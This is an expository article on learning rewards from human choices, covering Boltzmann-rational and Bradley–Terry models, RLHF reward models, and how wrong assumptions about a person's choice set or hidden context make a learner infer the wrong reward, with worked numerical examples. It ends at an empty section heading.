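# Wrong choice sets and hidden context in learning rewards from human preferences

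## How a reward is inferred from human choices

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. Without it, a designer who wants a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg would have to write a formula that scores the robot's behaviour from its sensor readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is far from clear how to write one. A reward-learning program instead takes a record of human choices and looks for a scoring formula that would explain them. Economists do much the same when they infer preferences from purchases, an approach called revealed preference. Companies now use reward learning to train the language models behind chatbots.

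Inferring a reward from a person's choices relies on a simple mathematical model of how people choose. The model has to be right about two things that an observer seldom sees in full: what other options the person had, and what besides the options influenced the choice. Researchers call a mistake about the options *choice-set misspecification* and an unrecorded influence *hidden context*.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

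An *alternative* is anything a person could choose, such as a product on a shelf, a path for a robot to follow, or an answer from a language model. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an alternative is. The literature uses "reward" and "utility" almost interchangeably, but it helps to use "utility" for a person's actual scale and "reward" for the learner's estimate of it. The *choice set* is the alternatives the person chose from.

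People do not reliably pick the best alternative in front of them, so most learners treat the best one as merely the likeliest. Under *Boltzmann-rational choice*, the probability of choosing an alternative is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general account of reward learning on this rule. In symbols, and leaving out one refinement that comes later, the probability of choosing alternative $c$ is

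$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r$ is the reward function, $C$ is the choice set and $\beta$ is a precision parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses blindly and every alternative is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability piles up on the best alternative. Jeon and colleagues also offered a justification for the exponential form. Take a person who comes, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available reward, and assume as little as possible about them beyond that (technically, maximise the entropy of their choices): the formula follows, and a wider margin means a lower $\beta$.

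The denominator is a sum over the choice set, and most problems with choice sets arise there. Suppose a café customer's utilities are 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water, with $\beta = 1$. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11, so she orders tea with probability 67%, coffee with 24% and water with 9%. If the café has run out of tea, the sum falls to 3.72 and the probability of coffee rises to 73%, although her tastes have not changed. An observer who does not know which drinks were available cannot work out how likely she was to order coffee.

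To learn from a choice, one runs the formula in reverse with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c, C) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

$P(r)$ is the learner's belief in a candidate reward function before the choice, and the left-hand side is the belief afterwards. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at first. One has the values just given, with tea highest, and the other reverses them, with 2 for water, 1 for coffee and 0 for tea. If the menu offers only coffee and water, the probability that the customer orders coffee is 73% under the first candidate and 27% under the second. When the customer orders coffee, the learner's belief in the first candidate therefore rises from 50% to 73%, even though tea wasn't on the menu. If the menu also offers tea, coffee ranks second under both candidates and has a probability of 24% under each, so the same order leaves the learner's belief in each candidate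 at 50%.

If the choices are independent given the reward, the evidence from each one multiplies. Ten orders of coffee from the two-drink menu would favour the tea-lover by about 22,000 to 1, while ten orders from the full menu would leave the odds unchanged. The learner's confidence therefore depends on the menu it assumes as well as on the orders. The full calculation is often intractable for realistic reward functions, so practitioners either approximate it or search for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

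### The Bradley–Terry model and its training loss

Much of the data now in use consists of choices between exactly two alternatives. With only $a$ and $b$ in the choice set, and with $\beta$ folded into the reward, the general formula shrinks to

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, the two alternatives are equally likely to be chosen. The better alternative is chosen 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the probability that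 one beats the other.

Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded winners probable. For a data set $D$ in which each entry holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the learner minimises the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the total loss if the learned reward puts the winner one point ahead, and 1.31 if it puts the winner one point behind. When people compare the same two responses many times and disagree, the loss for that pair is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency. A response that wins 73% of the time therefore ends up about one point ahead, regardless of why people chose the other response 27% of the time.

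A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, and not identifiable if two different values would produce the same data. Adding ten points to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so no number of comparisons could reveal the shift. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Comparisons also cannot separate the precision parameter $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is why one can fold $\beta$ into the reward. Such ambiguity is often harmless. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses *identifiable* in a looser sense, which requires only that unlimited preferences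 suffice to find a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy, Boltzmann-style comparisons carry strictly more information about the reward than error-free ones. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, a learner can infer only that she ranks tea higher, but if she chooses tea 73% of the time, it can also infer by how much. That inference is only as good as the learner's model of her errors, and Skalse and colleagues stressed that their result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise.

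Language models learn from comparisons in three stages, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes in detail. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example responses to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The developers used these comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss to train a *reward model*, which is a language model with its last layer removed, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The loss does not determine the zero point of the scale, so the developers set it such that the contractors' own example responses scored zero on average. In the final stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted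 the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. Liu and colleagues call this the standard pipeline. They also describe a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so any flaw in that assumption affects it too.

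### The choice set behind each kind of behaviour

Besides comparing options, people give evidence about the reward when they show a robot what to do, push it off course or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating all such behaviour as *reward-rational choice*, meaning an approximately reward-maximising choice from some set, even if the person never thought of it as a choice. Applying this idea requires the choice set and a *grounding function*. A reward function assigns numbers to things a robot might do, so it cannot directly score a shove or a sentence. The grounding function translates each alternative into robot behaviour, or into a probability distribution over behaviours, whose expected reward then enters the formula.

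| What the person does | Choice set | What each alternative stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths | The two paths on display | The path itself |
| Demonstrates a path | Every path the person could have demonstrated | The path itself |
| Corrects a moving robot by hand | Every displacement the person could have applied | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Leaves the surroundings in some state | Every state the surroundings could have been in | All the past human behaviour that would have led to that state, equally weighted |

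A comparison has an explicit choice set because someone put the two alternatives on the screen. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, however, people could give two responses that the formula does not include. They could call the two clips equally good, which the loss counted as half a win for each, or say that they could not compare them, which excluded the pair from the data.

The other three rows have implicit choice sets. Nobody could list all the paths that a demonstrator turned down, since a route of twenty steps with two options at each already allows over a million. Jeon and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because the person searches a set too large to display. They also saw a risk that a learner that never observes the set may assume the wrong one and infer a worse reward.

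What a robot can infer from an observed state depends on the alternatives people had. Suppose a robot arrives in a room where a paved path and a carpet both lead to its goal, and the carpet is pristine. People have evidently been walking around the carpet, so the robot should too. This inference depends on people having been able to walk on the carpet and choosing not to. If the carpet arrived that morning, its condition is not evidence of what anyone wanted. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, therefore defined the choice set for this case as the states a person could have reached in the time available. This definition is better, but it requires the learner to know how long people were there and what they were able to do.

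### Two assumptions that can fail

Each of these inferences depends on a *behavioural model*, an assumed link from reward to choice. The model is *misspecified* when people actually choose in some other way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of learning rewards from observed behaviour, regard some misspecification as unavoidable in practice, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. They proved that the standard models tolerate some errors but are very sensitive to others. Even a mild mistake about how steeply a person discounts the future, or about how actions change the environment, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

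A misspecified model can lead the learner to infer a single reward that is wrong. This differs from a failure of identifiability, in which several candidate rewards fit the data equally well and the learner can at least report the tie. Collecting more data of the same kind solves neither problem.

The person chooses from a set of options $C_H$, and the learner puts a set $C_R$ in the denominator. Standard practice assumes that the learner knows the choice set, so $C_R = C_H$. Skalse and Abate note that one generally has to treat the set of available actions as known. Freedman and colleagues let $C_H$ and $C_R$ differ. For example, a shopper may overlook the cheaper of two packs of peanuts while the learner assumes that she saw both.

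The other assumption is that no unrecorded variable affects the choice. The reward in the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who made the comparison or on what grounds. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term hidden context for influences that the reward model does not receive as input. Liu and colleagues likewise observe that the plain model treats all annotators (the people who supply the comparisons) as sharing one preference mechanism.

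The Boltzmann formula already allows for ordinary random error, as when a customer who slightly prefers tea orders coffee one morning. Wrong choice sets and hidden context are different problems, but hidden context can look exactly like random error in the data. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure would result if every contractor picked the better of two responses 84% of the time, or if 84% of contractors firmly preferred one response and 16% firmly preferred the other. A wrong noise formula is a separate problem. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance of a random answer, because raters go on making mistakes however far apart two clips are. Raters who err this way choose the better clip at most 95% of the time, and a plain Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices would give a reward gap of about three even if the true gap were ten.

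## What goes wrong when the choice set is misjudged

When a person chooses $c$ from $C_H$ but the learner assumes the options were $C_R$, the learner infers $P(r \mid c, C_R)$ instead of $P(r \mid c, C_H)$. Inference with $C_R \neq C_H$ is called *choice-set misspecification*. Freedman and colleagues stressed that $C_R$ is an assumption about the person's options and does not depend on what the robot can do. For example, a robot without arms can correctly assume that its owner could have lifted the kettle.

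### The unnoticed pack of peanuts

In their supermarket example, the shopper overlooks a cheap, plain pack of peanuts and buys an expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. $C_H$ therefore contains only the expensive pack, while $C_R$ contains both. The learner infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under "likes flash", the flashy pack has a reward of 2 and the plain pack 0. Under "likes value", the rewards are reversed. With $\beta = 1$ and both packs in the choice set, the probability of buying the flashy pack is 88% under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. Each purchase of the flashy pack multiplies the odds of "likes flash" by 7.4. Its probability rises from 50% to 88% after one purchase and 98% after two, and after five the odds are about 22,000 to 1. If the shopper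 in fact likes value, each of these purchases makes the learner more confident in the wrong hypothesis.

With the correct one-item choice set, the probability of buying the flashy pack is 100% under both hypotheses. The purchase is therefore not evidence for either one, and the learner's estimate stays at 50% however often she comes back.

This can happen even if the shopper sometimes notices the plain pack. Suppose she likes value and notices the plain pack on 30% of trips. She will then buy the flashy pack on about 74% of all trips. If she makes seven flashy purchases and three plain ones in ten trips, the three plain purchases cancel three of the flashy ones, and the remaining four give odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. In the long run, her purchases favour the correct hypothesis only if she notices the plain pack on more than about 57% of trips.

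### How an unseen alternative becomes evidence

Dividing the probability that the learner uses by the correct one shows where the mistake enters:

$$\frac{P(c \mid r, C_R)}{P(c \mid r, C_H)} = \frac{\sum_{c' \in C_H} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}{\sum_{c' \in C_R} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The term for the chosen alternative has cancelled, so the whole error comes from the denominators of the two choice formulas. When $C_R$ contains everything in $C_H$ and more, the right-hand side is the probability that someone with reward $r$, offered all of $C_R$, would have picked something in $C_H$. The learner therefore ends up with the belief it should hold if it had observed both the real choice and an imaginary one in which the person considered the extra alternatives and turned them all down. In the peanut example the real choice carries no information, so the whole update comes from the imaginary rejection.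 With ten purchases, the learner counts ten imaginary rejections.

Extra alternatives do no harm if they have the same reward under each hypothesis. If the shopper had weighed both packs, and the learner wrongly added a mouldy pack with a reward of −5 under either hypothesis, the learner's conclusion would not change. The plain pack causes trouble because its reward differs between the two hypotheses.

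The shopper is also an extreme case, since she noticed only one pack. If she likes value, that pack is the worst option in $C_R$, so her purchase moves the learner away from the truth. Suppose instead that she had also noticed a third pack, gaudier and more expensive, with a reward of 4 under "likes flash" and −2 under "likes value", but bought the flashy one. A learner with the correct two-pack choice set would move from 50% to 88% for "likes value". A learner that wrongly included the plain pack would stay at 50%, because her rejection of the gaudy pack is evidence for "likes value" and her supposed rejection of the plain pack is equally strong evidence against it.

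### Could not, did not notice, never thought of it

The shopper's problem was attention, but people's options can also differ from the assumed ones because of what they are able to do. In a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans warned that if a learner wrongly assumes that someone can take an action, it may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it.

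Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied this problem in assistive robotics. Their running example is a person who uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The controls are awkward, and the best the person can do is spill three quarters of the coffee. The robot assumes they could have chosen any path the arm is capable of, including ones that spill nothing, so it infers that they wanted to spill coffee.

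Using the wrong choice set can reverse what a learner infers from a demonstration. Suppose a demonstration can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a cup, but the person can manage only the last two and spills 75%. Under the hypothesis "wants it upright", each quarter of a cup kept is worth one point, and under "wants it spilled", each quarter spilled is worth one point. With $\beta = 1$ and equal prior probabilities, a learner that uses the correct choice set of two assigns 73% probability to "wants it upright", while one that assumes all five demonstrations were possible assigns 88% to "wants it spilled".

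Failures of attention are common among shoppers. *Advanced Consumer Behaviour Analysis*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that people notice logos, blocks of colour and strong contrasts but tend to neglect dense text and nutrition tables. The packs they look at most are not always the ones they like best or choose. Another review, *The Application of Biometric Approaches in Agri-Food Marketing*, describes a 2011 experiment by Reutskaja and colleagues in which people under time pressure chose well among the items they had seen. A learner could have a good model of how such shoppers choose and still be wrong about which items they chose from. Economists call the alternatives that a person noticed and weighed the *consideration set*, and have developed statistical methods for cases in which nobody observed it.

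Sometimes a person has to think of the alternatives rather than notice them. A waitress who asks "Can I get you something to drink?" has not listed the drinks. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes the customer's answer as a two-stage process, in which the customer assembles a choice set from memory and then picks from it. The customer cannot choose a drink that does not come to mind, however much they would have enjoyed it. More generally, *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that people could do an almost infinite number of things at any moment and do not consider most of them as options.

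All three causes can produce the same record of choices, but people need different help depending on the cause. Someone who cannot hold the cup level would like the robot to do it for them, while a shopper who missed the cheap pack may only need someone to point it out. Evidence beyond the choices also differs by cause. An eye tracker could show that the shopper never looked at the cheap pack, but not which drinks a customer failed to remember.

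A learner can be wrong about what a person knew without being wrong about the choice set. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the traveller knew the café was closed may infer a taste for walking. The traveller considered the trip and chose it, so the learner is right to include it in the choice set. But the learner fails to account for the traveller expecting to get a drink there.

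### Displayed menus and assumed menus

Misjudged choice sets are mainly a danger with implicit menus, which are still common. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, treats each step of a demonstration as a choice among all the actions in the environment. It also assumes that a person watching a robot can either switch it off or let it continue. If the person has left the room, they can't switch it off, but the learner still treats every uninterrupted run as approval, as in the peanut example.

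An instruction is also a choice from the things a speaker could have said. Jeon and colleagues discuss the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. They argue that the robot shouldn't do this, because someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. This inference is sensible for most speakers, but it depends on what else they might have thought to say.

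Even when annotators choose from an explicit menu, so the alternatives are known, they may not notice how those alternatives differ. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the reward difference between two responses by an attention factor, which can vary between comparisons, and adding a term for defaults such as a habit of picking the first response. Suppose one response contains a subtle error that makes it four points worse. With an attention factor of 0.1 and no default, annotators will choose the better response only 60% of the time, the same as if the true difference were 0.4 points and they gave it their full attention. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate reward, attention and defaults.

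Uneven attention can change the learned ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority is right about every pair. But the attention factor is ten times as large when annotators compare B with C as when they compare A with C. B therefore beats C by a wider margin than A does, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. The choice set is correct in this example, so displaying the menu solves only part of the problem.

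### When the choices reveal the mistake

If a person chooses something outside $C_R$, the robot has direct proof that it assumed the wrong choice set. The choice has zero probability under every candidate reward, so the posterior given by Bayes' rule is undefined. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

A designer can easily lose this warning. Jonnavittula and Losey note that it is trivial to add an observed demonstration to $C_R$ if it isn't already there. Adding it makes the calculation work again, but if the learner missed one of the person's options, it may well have missed others. The usual practice of including every feasible path removes the warning, since no demonstration can then fall outside the set.

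The learner gets no such warning when the choice is inside $C_R$. If a shopper buys the flashy peanuts every week because she has never seen the others, her purchases look the same as those of someone who loves flashy packaging. A learner that is free to adjust the rewards can fit these purchases arbitrarily closely by increasing the difference in reward between the packs. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the learner has correctly inferred what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

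The mistake can show when circumstances change, for instance if the shop moves the plain peanuts to eye level and the shopper starts buying them. Even then, the learner may attribute the change to random error. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. Their learner assumed that she planned rationally, apart from an unknown amount of random error. After six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did the task, the learner attributed the whole sequence to a high level of random error, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. The faulty assumption here concerned procrastination rather than the choice set, but any learner that also estimates how much random error people make can misinterpret unexpected behavior in this way.

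### A person who considers only paths to the goal

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from a wrong choice set by running the inference twice on the same choice, once with $C_H$ to get a belief $B_H$ and once with $C_R$ to get a belief $B_R$. They then compared the two beliefs in two ways.

*Entropy change* measures the effect on the learner's confidence. The entropy $H$ of a belief is zero when the learner is certain of one reward function and highest when it considers all of them equally likely. The entropy change is

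$$\Delta H = H(B_H) - H(B_R)$$

A positive value means that the wrong choice set has made the learner overconfident, and a negative value means underconfident. In the original peanut example, the learner should have stayed at 50% but went to 88%, so the entropy change is +0.33 (using natural logarithms). In the version with the gaudy third pack, the learner should have gone to 88% but stayed at 50%, so the change is −0.33.

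*Regret* measures the effect on what the robot does. For each belief, one takes the average reward function and finds the path $\xi$ that maximises it. The true reward function $r^*$ then scores both paths:

$$\text{regret} = r^*(\xi_H) - r^*(\xi_R)$$

Regret is measured against the path the robot would have taken with the correct choice set, which may not be the best possible path. Regret can therefore be negative if a wrong choice set happens to bring the learner closer to the true reward than the correct one would.

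They applied both measures to a simulated person with a bias. The simulation used a gridworld, a grid of squares that a robot crosses one step at a time. The reward depended on how much lava the path crossed, whether it reached a goal square and how many steps it took. The learner knew that the goal was worth 2 points and had to infer the other two weights from a demonstration. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as real people might if they took the word "goal" to mean "end". The learner treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also considered a path that avoided the lava and ended somewhere else.

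The best demonstration the person could think of was a long path to the goal that went through lava. The learner treated the lava-free path as one the person had considered and rejected, and so arrived at a very inaccurate belief about the reward. The entropy change was −0.614, so the learner was less confident than it should have been. The regret was 0.666, a third of what reaching the goal was worth. The two choice sets differed by a single path, and that difference caused the error. However, this is only one hand-built example, and Freedman and colleagues did not test whether real demonstrators share the bias.

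### Guessing low

Jonnavittula and Losey proved that watching people until they have shown everything they can do takes far too long, because people who are trying to give good demonstrations rarely give bad ones. Watching is therefore not a practical way to avoid guessing the choice set. Suppose the person with the joystick can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and $\beta = 5$. After 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot will have seen the cup turned over.

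They proposed that the robot should underestimate the choice set instead, based on a comparison of worst cases. If $C_R$ is too large, the learner can become completely confident in the wrong reward. If $C_R$ is too small, at worst it contains only the demonstration, and the learner learns nothing. They also proved that overestimating a person's options leads to overconfidence. Both results assume that the person always makes the best available choice. However, the gridworld learner used the Boltzmann formula, which allows for errors, and it became underconfident when its choice set was too large.

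In their method, $C_R$ contains the person's own demonstrations and clumsier versions of them, which the robot generates by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands, or holding each command for longer. The clumsier versions spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than either a standard learner that assumed every path was possible or one that compared the demonstrations only with randomly perturbed copies. It also had lower regret, measured this time against the best path under the true reward, and the students rated it higher. But Jonnavittula and Losey had designed the controls so that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted, which is the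 situation the method was built for. The method would probably also treat a skilled user's deliberate tilt of the cup as a mistake. Freedman and colleagues gave the opposite advice after an experiment with randomly drawn choice sets, suggesting that it is better to overestimate the choice set.

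## Five kinds of choice-set error and the harm each does

A learner can be wrong about someone's options in several ways, some far more harmful than others. Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors into five classes and compared them in simulation. Their results bear on whether a designer who has to guess should assume too many options or too few.

### The classification

Each class has a number and a letter. The number describes how the learner's set, $C_R$, relates to the person's set, $C_H$. A 1 means $C_R$ contains only some of the options in $C_H$. A 2 means it contains all of them plus others. A 3 means the sets partly overlap, and each contains something the other lacks. The letter depends on which set contains the best option, $c^*$, which has the highest true reward across both sets. An A means the person could have chosen $c^*$, and a B means it is only in the learner's set.

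The shopper who likes value but never sees the plain peanuts is a case of B2. The learner's set contains the one pack she could choose and also the plain peanuts, which she would have preferred. The person who spills coffee because of an awkward joystick is also a case of B2, since the robot's set includes carrying the cup level. An example of A1 is a robot that knows only three of the five routes its owner could walk to work, including her favourite. If the robot also thinks she could use a footbridge that has closed, and the footbridge is no better than her favourite, the class is A3.

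There is no class B1, because if every option in $C_R$ is also in $C_H$, then $C_R$ cannot contain a best option that the person lacks. This is the main argument for assuming too few options.

Freedman and colleagues also left out the case in which $c^*$ is in the person's set but missing from the robot's. A person who always takes the best option would choose $c^*$, and the robot would notice a choice it had thought impossible. But a person who sometimes takes the second-best option might not reveal the error. If the best option is one point better than the only alternative and $\beta = 1$, that person will pick the alternative 27% of the time. The five classes therefore cover every hidden error only if the person makes no mistakes.

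### The gridworld experiment

The simulation used four 20-by-20 grids. A robot started in the top left corner and could take up to 35 steps, in any of eight directions, towards a goal in the bottom right. Each square had a lava level between 0 and 1. The goal was worth 2 points and the learner had to infer the other two weights, for lava and for each step taken, as in the test with the goal-biased demonstrator.

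For each grid, Freedman and colleagues collected every path that was best under at least one reward the learner considered possible. They then drew pairs of sets, $C_H$ and $C_R$, at random from this collection. They drew six pairs per class in each grid, for a total of 24 per class. The simulated person always demonstrated the best path in $C_H$. The learner used the Boltzmann formula, so it allowed for mistakes that the person never made.

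| Class | What the learner assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | All of them, and more | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Some of them, and others | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | All of them, and more | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Some of them, and others | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

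The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set usually did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The averages come from a minority of bad cases. The worst regret in B3 was 24.7, more than twelve times the value of reaching the goal, compared with 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2. That one case accounts for half of the B3 average, and the other 23 average about 1.07. The B3 mean is also only about 1.6 standard errors above zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that B3 errors can be disastrous than of how much harm they do on average.

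The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images. Independent random draws would almost never produce this, so the A2 pairs were presumably the A1 pairs with the two sets swapped. If so, the two rows of the table describe the same 24 comparisons.

### How a wrong choice set can help

Regret is negative when the wrong choice set leads the robot to a better path than the correct set would have. Suppose our shopper likes value, but this time she overlooks the flashy pack and buys the plain one. A learner with the correct one-item choice set learns nothing and stays at 50%. If it then has to buy peanuts for her, it rates both packs equally, and picking one at random earns 1 point on average. A learner that wrongly assumes she saw both packs becomes 88% confident that she likes value and buys the plain pack for 2 points, so the regret is −1.

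This is a case of A2. The learner treats the shopper as having rejected the other pack, but she never saw it. She would have rejected it if she had, so the learner is right about her preference, although its confidence has no basis in what she did.

A designer cannot choose to make only this kind of error. If $C_R$ is larger than $C_H$, the person's tastes determine whether the class is A2 or B2. A shopper who likes flash but sees only the plain pack will also buy the plain pack. The learner will again become 88% confident that she likes value, and this time the regret is +1. If the two tastes are equally common, the gains and losses cancel.

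A wrong choice set cannot beat the correct one on average if the learner has a correct prior and a correct model of people's mistakes, because Bayes' rule with the correct choice set then makes the best possible use of each choice. The average is over all the tastes the learner considered possible, so it includes both the A2 and B2 cases. The gridworld learner's model of mistakes was wrong. It expected mistakes from a person who made none, so it gave each choice too little weight. Imaginary rejections could sometimes make up for this.

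### How the learner infers the opposite of the truth

In one of the B3 cases that Freedman and colleagues examined, the person disliked both lava and long walks but could choose only between two poor paths. The person chose the one with slightly less lava. The researchers compared what two learners with different choice sets would infer from this choice.

One learner's set, of class B2, contained both of the person's paths and a few others, including shorter ones that crossed the same amount of lava. The learner correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but it also inferred that they liked long paths, because they seemed to have turned down shorter ones.

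The other learner's set was of class B3 and left out the path the person actually rejected. Of the remaining paths, the person's was the longest and crossed the most lava. The learner therefore inferred that the person liked long walks and lava, when the person actually disliked both. A robot that acts on this belief will look for long routes through lava and can keep losing points for up to 35 moves.

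Freedman and colleagues explain that B3 does harm because the person's choice can be the worst option in $C_R$. In B2 this cannot happen if the person had at least two options of different value, because $C_R$ still contains the worse option they turned down. The peanut example is an exception because the shopper saw only one pack.

A learner can move away from the truth even when its set contains an option worse than the one the person chose. In the earlier example, the person could spill only 75% or 100% of the coffee and spilled 75%. A learner that assumes all five levels of spillage were possible wrongly becomes 88% confident that the person wanted to spill it. Removing the 100% spill from the learner's set changes the class from B2 to B3 and raises this confidence to 95%. The confidence rises because the learner no longer accounts for the person's rejection of the 100% spill, which was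 weak evidence that they didn't want to spill the coffee.

### The zero-regret theorem

Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret from choice-set errors is exactly zero when two conditions hold. The first is that the sets are sampled symmetrically, so that for any two sets $X$ and $Y$, the learner is as likely to assume $Y$ when the truth is $X$ as to assume $X$ when the truth is $Y$. The second is that the person makes the same choice $c$ from either set.

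For the proof, let $V(X, c)$ be the true return when the learner interprets $c$ as a choice from $X$ and acts on what it infers. If the person's set is $X$ and the learner assumes $Y$, then

$$\text{regret}(X, Y) = V(X, c) - V(Y, c)$$

If we exchange the two sets, the person still chooses $c$, so the regret is $V(Y, c) - V(X, c)$, the same number with the opposite sign. Both situations are equally likely, so the two regrets cancel on average.

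The proof pairs each error with its reverse and does not use the Boltzmann formula or Bayes' rule, so it would work for any method of inference, however bad. The theorem therefore does not imply that individual errors are harmless. The average regret over A1 and A2 together was zero, but the standard deviation within each class was about 0.49, a quarter of the value of the goal.

The premise about the person's choice holds in the A classes if the person never makes mistakes, since $c^*$ is in both sets and they will choose it from either. It fails by definition in the B classes, where $c^*$ is missing from the person's set but they would have chosen it from the learner's. The theorem therefore does not apply to the B classes, where the experiment found most of the harm.

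Real errors are also unlikely to be symmetric. Designers who put every feasible path into $C_R$ always err towards too many options, and no matching errors in the other direction cancel theirs. Shoppers also err in only one direction, by overlooking packs that are on the shelf.

Freedman and colleagues note that the same proof works for entropy change, the measure of over- and underconfidence. They report a positive median entropy change for A3 and interpret it as a tendency towards overconfidence, but the proof casts doubt on this. Swapping the sets in an A3 pair produces another A3 pair, so if the random sampling treated the two sets alike, entropy changes in A3 should be spread evenly around zero. With only 24 pairs, the positive median could easily be chance.

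### The case for a large set and the case for a small one

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large $C_R$. They reason that this makes B3 errors, which were the worst, less likely and A2 errors, which were slightly helpful on average, more likely.

But a larger $C_R$ also makes B2 errors more likely, because each option added to the learner's set is another chance that the best one is beyond the person's reach. For example, a designer who starts with exactly the right set and adds a perfect demonstration that nobody could give with the joystick creates a B2 error. We cannot infer from the experiment how often this would happen with real people, because it used randomly drawn sets, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge are not a realistic model.

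Jonnavittula and Losey argue for a small $C_R$. Their proofs consider a person who makes no mistakes and a learner that models the person this way. Under each candidate reward, the observed choice has probability 1 if it is the best option in $C_R$ and 0 otherwise. The learner therefore keeps only the candidates under which the choice was best.

If $C_R$ is part of $C_H$ and includes the person's choice, the learner can never discard the true reward. The choice was the best in $C_H$, so it is also the best in any part of $C_H$ that contains it. In practice, the empty cell B1 means that a learner guaranteed to have listed only real options is also guaranteed to be in one of the A classes.

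A superset offers no such guarantee. Suppose the robot considers three candidates in the coffee example: the person wants to keep all the coffee, pour it all out, or leave exactly a quarter of it in the cup. The person can spill only 75% or 100%, and spills 75%. With the correct choice set, the robot discards "pour it all out" and keeps the other two. If it assumes that the person could have spilled any amount, it also discards "keep all the coffee", because a person who wanted that would have spilled none. All the probability is now on leaving a quarter. Further demonstrations cannot bring back "keep all the coffee", even if it was correct, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

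The true reward survives a superset if every added option is worse than the person's choice under that reward. The extra options may even help the learner discard wrong candidate rewards. For an error-free person, then, the true reward survives in all three A classes and is lost in both B classes. The learner can't tell whether its error is in an A class or a B class, but it can guarantee an A class by assuming too few options, though it may then learn little or nothing.

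### Simulations and a test with a robot arm

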